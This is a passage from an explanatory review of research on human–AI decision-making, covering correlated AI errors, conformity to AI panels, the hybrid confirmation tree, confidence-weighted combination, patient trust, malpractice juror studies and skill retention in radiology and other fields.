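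That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. By this measure, two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. The human figures also come from other research, which used different questions, and the models date from around 2024. Still, agreement among three AIs is clearly weaker evidence than agreement among three independent opinions.

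People may not allow for this. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. Their first answers were right 64 percent of the time on average. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 percent of the time.

Three AIs improved final accuracy over one AI in two of the three tasks, from 70.6 to 73.7 percent for income and from a median of 64 to 68 percent for dating. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

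People's responses depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed with one another. The table shows how often people with three advisers switched to the majority's answer when it contradicted their own.

| Task | Correct advice, AIs unanimous | Correct advice, AIs split | Wrong advice, AIs unanimous | Wrong advice, AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
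| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Advice from a panel of AIs was much more persuasive when the panel was unanimous, whether the advice was correct or wrong. It made sense for people to follow unanimous panels more readily, because those panels were right more often, but people were no better at spotting when a unanimous panel was wrong. Even though they had answered first, they gave up most of their correct answers when three AIs unanimously contradicted them.

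People switched answers less often when even one AI dissented. In the reoffending task, they switched in 67 percent of disagreements with a unanimous panel of five, 38 percent when the panel split four to one, and 21 percent when it split three to two. After a three-to-two split, people were less confident than before the advice and no more accurate.

Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, while others thought it was sensible to count the AIs' votes. On average, they rated the pressure they felt from the AIs at only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. They may therefore have conformed mostly because they judged that several advisers are more likely to be right than one. In a second experiment with 88 more people, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or how often people switched answers.

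### What seeing other people's answers does to a crowd

Variety can also be lost when people see one another's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 people on simple estimation tasks. Seeing others' estimates made people's own estimates more similar without making the group's collective estimate more accurate. People also became more confident without good reason. An outsider who took the narrow range of answers as a sign of reliability would have been misled, because the true value now lay closer to the edge of that range.

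However, a group's answers can become more accurate even as they become less varied. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their guesses are 100, 60 and 50, which average 70. The first person is sure of the answer and keeps it. The other two each move halfway toward the average of the other people's estimates, to 67.5 and 65. The three estimates are now closer together, and their average has risen to 77.5. If all three had moved halfway, the average would have stayed at 70. The average improves in this example because the person who knows most moves least, as Yaniv's more knowledgeable students did.

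*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and colleagues, 2017) found that social influence reliably improved group estimates in decentralized networks, where no one person has much more influence than the rest. According to Northwestern University's short summary of the experiment, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, centralized networks made group estimates worse. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralization depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

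An AI that advises everyone is like the person at the center of a centralized network, because it influences everyone else. The comparison is imperfect because the AI may be more accurate than anyone in the group, in which case moving toward its answer can improve the group's average.

Exchanging information is riskier for yes-or-no decisions than for estimates. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) found in *The Crowd Classification Problem* that it usually enlarges whichever side already has the majority, whether or not that side is right. If most of a group starts out wrong, more members therefore tend to become wrong, and their growing agreement makes the answer look better supported. If an AI's mistake has already led most of a department to the wrong diagnosis, discussion among colleagues could spread the error.

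### First answers and revised answers

A first answer recorded before the AI's output appears can't have been influenced by the AI's answer to that case, but the AI may already have influenced how the person judges such cases. Green and Chen thought their participants' first answers improved because people had learned from the algorithm's earlier estimates. People can also learn an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute treat this as an established risk in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, and found that warnings can reduce it.

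Past exposure to AI advice doesn't necessarily make first answers more alike. In a second experiment by He and colleagues, 80 trainees had AI advice for 15 lung scans and then diagnosed 15 more without it. On the later scans, their simulated committees scored 2.6 points lower than they would have if their members' errors had been independent. The gap was 5.2 points for trainees who had never had AI advice. Years of working with the same software could have a different effect.

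Spiro looked for a longer-term influence in forecasts by users of Metaculus, a prediction website, on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved toward the language models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so the result is inconclusive.

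Answers revised after seeing the AI's advice may not be independent, even on the case at hand. In the first courtroom experiment by Agudo and colleagues, a clear majority of the answer-first group's first answers to the third case were right. After the group saw the AI's wrong rating, the right verdict and "medium" tied for the most answers.

None of the answer-first experiments described here reports how strongly people's errors were correlated before and after revision. *More Isn't Always Better* collected both sets of answers but reported only accuracy, reliance and confidence. The ultrasound study by Barinov and colleagues comes closest, because it measured how closely the radiologists' ratings agreed before and after the advice. But people also agree more when more of them are right, so the higher agreement doesn't show that they shared more errors. Researchers could measure shared errors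 with data that answer-first experiments already collect, by comparing how often two people give the same wrong answer before the advice with how often they do after it.

Until someone does, a hospital that wants independent opinions should use the first answers. Berger and colleagues do this by combining the first answers with the AI's using a fixed rule, so nobody revises an answer after seeing the advice.

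## Is it better to combine independent answers than to let a person revise?

A radiologist who answers first and then sees conflicting AI advice has to decide whether to change her answer, and people often make that decision badly. A hospital can remove that decision by collecting her answer and the AI's independently and combining them with a fixed rule.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree is a simple rule of this kind:

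1. A person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If the answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person answers without seeing either of them, and the second person's answer is final.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give a formula for its accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It assumes that both people are equally accurate and that all errors are independent:

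accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

Here h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's accuracy. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person picks the right answer.

If radiologists are right on 70 percent of X-rays and a program is right on 80 percent, the three terms are 56, 9.8 and 16.8 percent. The tree is therefore right on 82.6 percent of X-rays, compared with 75.4 percent for one radiologist with AI advice. It needs a second radiologist for 38 X-rays in 100, so 100 X-rays take 138 readings. A majority vote of three radiologists would be right on 78.4 percent. It would take 242 readings per 100 X-rays, even if the third radiologist read only the X-rays on which the first two disagreed.

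This is the formula for advised decisions with h in place of both H and 1 − F. The second radiologist has to judge only the X-ray, not the program's advice.

### The tree against AI advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points on average, though in four datasets the plausible range for the difference included zero.

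The table shows how each method resolved disagreements between the first person and the AI.

| Final answer was right | Only the AI was right (21% of all cases) | Only the first person was right (13%) |
|---|---|---|
| First person, after advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person, in the tree | 71% | 47% |

The tree made much better use of correct AI answers but was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. Choosing between the two methods by counting accepted AI errors would therefore favor the less accurate one.

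Berger and colleagues say advice did worse because people can't distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough and because they accept too little of it. Accepting too little seems to matter more. If we treat the second person's answers as decisions to accept or reject advice, the average rates give a discrimination score of 0.48, barely above the 0.43 for people with advice. Response bias differs much more, at −0.31 for the second person and 0.63 for people with advice. This calculation is rough because it uses averages across very different tasks, but it suggests that people could have come close to the tree's accuracy simply by accepting more advice.

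One dataset gives some direct support for this. People judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right only 51 percent of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. The tree beat plain advice by 6.6 points, its largest advantage in any dataset. But when the experimenters told people how accurate the AI was, advice beat the tree by 6 points. By the formula, a tree with people this inaccurate is right only about 70 percent of the time, because the second person is right only about half the time.

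That was one of 16 comparisons between the tree and people who received explanations or other additional information. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three, all of which used the hotel reviews. Three of the 11 wins were against groups that had less information, because they saw only explanations, such as highlighted words, without the AI's verdict.

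The second person's accuracy also matters. In five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into thirds by accuracy. The tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice when someone from the least accurate third broke the ties, and 5.6 to 17 points better when someone from the most accurate third did. A hospital could therefore reserve its best radiologists for disagreements, although some of this gain comes from having a better radiologist read the X-ray.

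### Is the comparison fair?

Nobody in these datasets worked as a tie-breaker. Berger and colleagues took answers that people had given without AI and combined them into every possible pair. In a real hospital, the second radiologist would know that a colleague and the program had disagreed on every X-ray she received, and that might change how she read them. The first radiologist might also read less carefully, knowing that someone else would settle any dispute. The hospital could hide the disagreements by mixing in some X-rays on which the first radiologist and the program agreed, which would also help it find errors that both had made.

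Real AI programs don't always give a clear answer. In the dataset on news headlines, the AI was unsure about 65 percent of the true headlines, and the analysis counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. A decision tree used in practice would need a rule for unsure answers.

In at least three of the ten datasets, covering rearrest, deepfakes and one of the two skin cancer tasks, the advised people answered before they saw the AI's advice. The tree's advantage in these three was between 4.6 and 5.8 points. Both methods started with an answer that the AI's advice on that case had not influenced, so protecting that answer can't explain the tree's advantage, but they differed in who settled disagreements.

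The tree needed a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset (Berger and colleagues also give the lower figure as 22 percent), while the advised people always decided alone. A fairer comparison would let the first radiologist revise her answer after seeing the advice, then send any remaining disagreement to a second radiologist who has not seen the advice. None of the ten datasets includes this arrangement, but its results for the running example can be estimated from the published rates. One of the table's two middle columns shows the estimate if the second radiologist's errors are independent of everyone else's, and the other shows the estimate based on the observed rates of 71 and 47 percent.

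| Method | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with observed rates | X-rays that need a second radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 80.0% | 80.0% | None |
| One radiologist with advice | 75.4% | 75.4% | None |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 79.6% | 38% |
| Advice, then a second radiologist if needed | 83.1% | 80.7% | 27% |

On these figures, letting the first radiologist revise does no harm if a second radiologist is available, and it saves the second radiologist some time. Much of the tree's advantage over advice therefore seems to come from the additional person. The estimate is optimistic if the X-rays still in dispute after advice are unusually hard. It also depends on the program being more accurate than the radiologists. If the program and the radiologists were each right on 75 percent of X-rays and all errors were independent, the tree would be 1.2 points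 better than advice followed by a second radiologist.

### The tree against the AI alone

The tree changes the program's answer only when two people independently contradict it, so it is more accurate than the program alone only if those two people are usually right when they do. If two radiologists are each right on 70 percent of X-rays and their errors are independent, they are right on 84.5 percent of the X-rays they agree on. The tree would then improve on any program that is less than 84.5 percent accurate.

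In practice, people often contradict a correct AI for the same reason, such as a misleading shadow. The average rates in the ten datasets imply that two people overruled the AI rightly in about 6 percent of all cases and wrongly in about 6 percent, so the tree was no more accurate than the AI alone.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* reports a less favorable result from six datasets, only one of which (on deepfake videos) shares a source with the ten. The tree was less accurate than the AI in all six, even where the AI was only slightly better than individual people. But it beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, while using 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions. It also beat majority votes of 15 people. In five of the six datasets, people's answers correlated more strongly with one another's than with the AI's, so replacing a human voter with the AI added a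 more independent opinion as well as a more accurate one.

If accuracy were the only concern, the AI alone would often be the better choice. The tree makes the most sense where a hospital already pays for several opinions or won't let software decide without a person.

### How radiologists misread a second opinion

A radiologist who receives advice from an AI program has more information than the program, because she also has her own reading of the X-ray. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examined why this doesn't make her more accurate. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates.

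The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve. The advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

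log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. For an ideal decision-maker, b and d both equal 1, and she counts the AI's evidence only to the extent that it adds to her own reading.

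The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. First, they gave the AI too little weight, with an estimated b of 0.26 and d of 0.87. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 50 percent, and the AI's new evidence should multiply the odds by nine. She should raise her estimate to 90 percent, but with this b she would raise it to only about 64 percent.

The radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose an abnormality is rare, a radiologist has noticed a shadow and puts the probability at 50 percent, and the AI says 30 percent. Taken alone, 30 percent is high for a rare condition, so she may become more suspicious. But her own estimate already includes the shadow, and the AI's lower estimate should reassure her. In about a fifth of assessments, ignoring this overlap would push a radiologist's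 estimate in the wrong direction. In those cases, radiologists' estimates got worse on average when they saw the AI's estimate.

Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but it can't by itself make a decision worse than one made without the AI. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own can make a decision worse, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address only one of the two mistakes.

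Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, depending on the AI's confidence. When they gave missed abnormalities a very heavy weight, the best policy involved a radiologist in about half the cases, mostly without AI assistance. Jain and colleagues divided their fact-checking task in a similar way and also gained accuracy. Unlike the tree, this approach never needs a second person, but the AI decides some cases alone.

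### Ranked lists from physicians and language models

Voting doesn't help when one person and one AI answer a yes-or-no question. If their votes count equally, every disagreement is a tie, and if one vote counts for more, it always decides the answer. Voting can help when a question has many possible answers, because the person and the AI can each rank several of them.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined lists of this kind. They used 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had written for 2,133 cases on an online training platform, and asked five language models to list five diagnoses for each case. A diagnosis scored one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the physician or model that wrote the list,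 then added up the results for each diagnosis.

Suppose a physician lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, while a model lists pneumonia, heart failure and then a blood clot. With equal weights, pneumonia scores 1.5, the blood clot about 1.33 and heart failure 0.5. Pneumonia ranks first in the combined list because the model put it first and the physician put it second, while the blood clot was first on one list but third on the other.

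Adding a single physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time, and a group of five physicians had listed it 55 to 65 percent of the time. The models were more likely to agree with one another than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. Physicians and models therefore tended to give different wrong diagnoses, so correct diagnoses accumulated more points when their answers were combined.

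These groups were also simulated, and Zöller and colleagues think the improvement is probably an upper limit for real clinics. The platform's editors may have favored instructive cases over routine ones. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now far out of date. Physicians added the least to the best model, so they might add less to today's much stronger ones.

The study also did not test what happens when a physician sees the combined list. Zöller and colleagues suggest showing it to the physician responsible for the final diagnosis, but the list would then become advice, which the physician could again misuse.

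### Weighting answers by confidence

A rule can also settle yes-or-no disagreements between one person and one AI if both say how sure they are. If their errors are independent and their stated probabilities are accurate, the calculation is:

combined odds = person's odds × AI's odds ÷ odds before anyone looks at the case

Suppose half of a set of X-rays show a nodule, so the odds beforehand are 1. For one X-ray, the radiologist's estimate of the probability of a nodule is 30 percent and the program's is 90 percent. Their odds are about 0.43 and 9, which multiply to 3.9, or a probability of 79 percent, so the rule gives the program's answer, that there is a nodule. If the program's estimate were 60 percent, the combined probability would be 39 percent and the rule would give the radiologist's answer, that there is none.

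A hospital needs past cases with known answers to combine the answers safely. It has to check whether the program is right nine times out of ten when it gives a probability of 90 percent, and do the same for each radiologist. It also has to measure how much their errors overlap, or the formula will count the same shadow twice, as the radiologists did. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, a statistical model with weights fitted to such cases would rate an abnormal X-ray above a normal one 88 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the AI alone. That gain is modest, but the radiologists who saw the AI's estimates did not improve on average.

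Zöller and colleagues learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each weight started at 1 and grew with every correct diagnosis, most when the rest of the group was wrong. Many physicians had diagnosed too few cases for an individual weight, so all physicians shared one. Learned weights usually beat equal weights, but groups with equal weights generally did better than individual physicians or models.

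When the correct answers are unknown, a hospital can estimate each person's accuracy from how often they agree with the others, because accurate people tend to agree on correct answers. This fails if most of the group makes the same error, because anyone who avoids it will look unreliable.

The tree has no weights to learn, which is its main practical advantage over these methods. But a hospital still has to know that the program is at least about as accurate as its radiologists. If it isn't, the tree could be less accurate than a majority vote of three radiologists.

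### Who is responsible when a rule decides?

In the tree, every final answer comes from at least one person who examined the case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* argues that this guarantees human agency and accountability. It does let a patient or a court ask a particular radiologist why she gave that answer. But neither radiologist has compared the conflicting answers, and the first may never learn that she was overruled. If she noticed something the second radiologist missed, she has no chance to point it out.

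Other rules make responsibility less clear. Under the confidence rule, the program's answer can override that of the only radiologist who looked at the X-ray, so the final answer may be one that no person supports. When the AI decides a case alone, no person has given an answer they could defend.

The people who design the rule also make decisions that affect patients, such as where to set the program's threshold. In the tree, if the threshold is so low that the program reports a nodule on every X-ray, the result is positive when at least one radiologist sees a nodule. If it is so high that the program never reports one, both radiologists have to see it. Thresholds in between let the hospital trade missed cancers against false alarms. The hospital should be responsible for that choice, because no individual radiologist controls it.

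Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might also respond strategically if a system combined their stated beliefs with the AI's. A radiologist who is 70 percent sure could say 95 percent so that her answer outweighs the program's. The hospital could detect this by comparing her stated confidence with her results, but only after enough cases with known outcomes. The tree uses only a yes or no answer, so she can't gain influence by overstating her confidence.

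## What do these designs cost, and do people learn from them?

People are often about equally accurate whether they see AI advice before or after giving their first answer, so a hospital may choose between the two designs for other reasons. Having radiologists answer first can take longer, but it might also reassure patients, change how a jury sees a mistake or help the radiologists keep their skills.

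### The price in seconds

Swaroop and colleagues measured how much time these designs take by putting people under time pressure. Each participant chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a list of if-then rules. The best medicine scored 1, the second-best 0.5 and the others 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second-best 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, so on its own it would have scored 70 percent.

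In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with a single design or a random mix of designs. Some saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per alien.

| | No AI | Upfront advice | Answer-first advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per alien, no clocks | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per alien, with clocks | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Score, no clocks | 66% | 77% | 79% |
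| Score, with clocks | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Over-reliance, no clocks | | 41% | 36% |
| Over-reliance, with clocks | | 59% | 44% |

Over-reliance here includes repeating the AI's second-best answers as well as its wrong ones. Without the clocks, the two kinds of advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With the clocks, people who saw the advice upfront were significantly faster and over-relied significantly more, but scored about the same.

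At those speeds, someone in a hurry could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with upfront advice and 22 with answer-first advice. Multiplying by the average scores gives about 22 and 17 points, respectively. Upfront advice would therefore get more done in a queue of routine cases, even though people over-rely on it more. The case for it is weaker in radiology, because reading seven more X-rays does not make up for missing a cancer.

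A hospital could save time by asking for a first answer only where it helps most. In an exploratory analysis of the group that got a mix of designs under time pressure, people who tended to over-rely scored 55 percent on hard puzzles with upfront advice and 70 percent when they answered first. The other participants did about equally well either way and were usually faster with upfront advice. But mixing designs may have a drawback. Without time pressure, people over-relied on upfront advice more when they got it only some of the time.

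Evidence on whether upfront advice saves clinicians time is mixed. It sped up the search for lung nodules, but the veterinary radiologists took about as long with either design. Swaroop and colleagues also describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider an answer. A busy radiologist may also keep her first answer because she has no time to weigh the advice.

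### What patients think of the order

People in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex than upfront advice. Patients, who never operate the software, may still prefer a doctor who answers first. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 people in Germany to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations, such as an emergency visit for a detached retina. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in the eye images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor either looked at the images and the AI's output together or gave an assessment before seeing the output.

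The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the doctor used | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlights, upfront | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlights, after the doctor's assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI diagnosis, upfront | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI diagnosis, after the doctor's assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

People trusted the decision least when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis before assessing the images. When the doctor assessed the images first, trust rose by about half a point and was no longer significantly lower than when the AI gave only highlights. The order did not significantly change how willing people were to follow the advice, perhaps because every consultation ended with a worrying result that called for treatment.

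An earlier experiment with 489 people also found that participants disliked the doctor seeing the AI's diagnosis upfront. Some suggested that the doctor answer first, and one wrote that the doctor should not "be primed by the AI's suggestion". They expected this to protect the doctor from the AI's mistakes, but experiments with clinicians haven't established that it does. Patients' trust is therefore a reason to use the design only if the hospital doesn't exaggerate its benefits.

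The participants were about 25 years old on average, mostly women and mostly part-time students, so they may not react as older eye patients would. They also never learned what the AI had concluded. Patients who hear about a disagreement may want an explanation as well as the right order of events. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 90.5 percent of 222 patients said that a doctor who disagrees with the AI should explain why.

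### In front of a jury

A radiologist who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong may have more trouble in court than one who never used it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock-juror experiments led by Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

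In the brain-bleed case, 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, 50 percent did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 percent did when the AI had found it. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more lenient. For example, when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling them how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

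A second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the order of reading matters. It gave 282 people a similar case, in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

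When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 percent of the jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result (p = 0.0002). Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, compares the 52.9 percent with the 56.3 percent who sided with the patient when there was no AI. Answering first seems to have removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although the 52.9 and 56.3 percent figures come from different experiments.

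The radiologist who answered before seeing the AI's result also looked at the scan twice, so the mock jurors may have been rewarding the independent judgment or just the extra effort. They might have viewed a radiologist who checked the scan twice with the AI's result just as favorably. The jurors also decided from a short description, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors.

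In both versions, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. A recorded first answer could have a very different effect in other cases, as the table shows.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What a lawyer could argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The radiologist judged the scan independently and then checked it again, or she ignored a correct warning |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She had the right diagnosis and gave it up because of the software |
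| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Two independent opinions agreed, so the finding was hard to see |

The record could expose her most in the second row, because it would show that she could have made the right diagnosis alone. With upfront advice, nobody would know this. These experiments did not test how jurors would treat her, so the finding that answering first lowers the risk of losing a case may not apply to her.

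The AI's answer can be used in court even if the radiologist's first answer was never recorded. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A patient's lawyer could then show that the software had found a bleed, while the radiologist would have no record that she had examined the scan independently.

Fear of being sued could also change radiologists' decisions. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer unnecessary scans and anxiety as a result. If so, radiologists may accept more positive findings from an AI at work than in an experiment where nobody can sue them.

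The radiology company vRad runs its AI only after a radiologist has signed the report. Carey explains that the company uses language models to help determine whether the report mentions a critical finding, such as a brain bleed, and compares this with the AI's reading of the scan. If the two conflict, a second radiologist reviews the case and sends it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. This is a disagreement-only design with a human reviewer between the AI and the first radiologist. It keeps the first reading free of the AI's influence, but another doctor may act on the signed report before a correction arrives.

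A change in the law could alter all of this. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents, and that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients.

### Learning from a comparison

Someone who answers first can compare their answer with the AI's and might learn from the difference, but the AI can be wrong. If the radiologist in the running example treated the program's answers as the truth, she would learn the wrong lesson from 14 of every 38 disagreements. She would also take the program's agreement as confirmation on the 6 X-rays in 100 that both misread.

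A biopsy result would correct both kinds of mistake. It would also help her learn when to trust the program, provided she knew her own first answer. She might find, for example, that the program is usually right about small nodules, but that she does better alone near the collarbone, where it often mistakes blood vessels for cancer. If she saw the advice first, she could still learn where the program goes wrong, but not whether she would have done better there on her own.

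In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested how much people learn from advice. Participants compared pairs of meals and said which had more of a nutrient such as fat. Each fact about nutrition came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third measured what they had learned.

The learning score was the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. For example, someone who went from 60 to 70 percent correct gained 10 of a possible 40 points and scored 0.25.

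| Help with the second question | First experiment (251 people) | Second experiment (268 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" or "Not quite" afterward | 0.189 | 0.157 |
| The same, plus an explanation | 0.325 | 0.354 |
| Upfront AI advice with an explanation | 0.206 | |
| Answer-first AI advice with an explanation | | 0.121 |

Neither kind of AI advice taught people significantly more than a bare "Correct" or "Not quite". Gajos and Mamykina expected answering first to help by making people think harder about the explanation. People who answered first used the advice, and their answers to the second question improved a good deal, but they did no better on the third.

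Explained feedback worked much better than the AI's advice, although both came after people had answered. The advice was always right, so it was as informative as the feedback. But participants believed the AI was sometimes wrong, and nobody told them whether they had been right. Knowing for certain which answer was right seems to have mattered more than answering first. The test came only minutes after a single lesson on each fact, so the experiments can't rule out slower learning over months of work.

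People may learn more when an explanation shows how the AI's choice differs from the one they would probably make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, using predictions of what each person would choose. The explanations improved people's skill at deciding without AI more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and they didn't make decisions less accurate. Answer-first advice might suit such explanations well, because the software has already recorded the person's answer and wouldn't need to predict it.

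### Seventy-four studies, hardly any feedback

Most experiments on AI advice give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from a well-known review, which had found that people working with an AI do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback in any condition.

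The re-analysis measured how far the pair outperformed its better member, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that the pair did worse.

| Studies | Number of results | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With outcome feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
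| AI explanations and outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Pairs seemed to do better with feedback, especially when the AI also explained its advice. But both estimates for studies with feedback could easily be zero or negative. The only clear result is that pairs did worse than their better member when people got explanations without feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues estimate an 84 percent probability that feedback goes with better results overall, and a 97 percent probability where the AI gave explanations.

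None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. The pattern held after adjusting for other features of the studies, but the researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The published estimates also don't separate advice shown upfront from advice shown after a person's first answer.

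Feedback can do harm when outcomes depend partly on chance, as it did when Green and Chen's participants began making extreme predictions. It should work better for radiologists, because a biopsy usually gives a clear answer. But they may never learn whether they were right about the patients they sent home, unless those patients return with cancer.

### Skill without the AI

Answering first could protect skill even if it teaches nothing new, because radiologists still read every X-ray unaided. The most discussed evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspicious growths on live video. Before clinics introduced the software, experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the procedures they performed without it.

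*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt that this result shows lost skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Two related measures, including how often doctors found advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also treats the result as a signal from a weak design. Since the software gave its advice upfront, the study couldn't show whether answering first would have prevented a decline.

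Randomized experiments with language models give mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and 191 of them could use an AI for some of the problems. Those 191 later did worse than the others when working without the AI, and gave up more readily. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who could use an AI while studying did better on a later test without it, and that part of the gain remained after a week.

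How people use the AI may explain some of the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gains in the student experiment were concentrated among those who asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their gains once they had to work alone. But the students chose how to use the AI, and the more able or motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

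People can also easily mistake the AI's skill for their own. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did worse alone afterward than their results with an AI suggested.

These experiments compared having an AI with not having one. *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (2023) tested timing more directly. Some students were advised to solve homework problems themselves before asking a language model. This may have helped their homework less than other kinds of guidance did, and their final exam results without the model were similar to those of students given other guidance. The students didn't have to follow the advice, so a system that enforced it might have had a larger effect.

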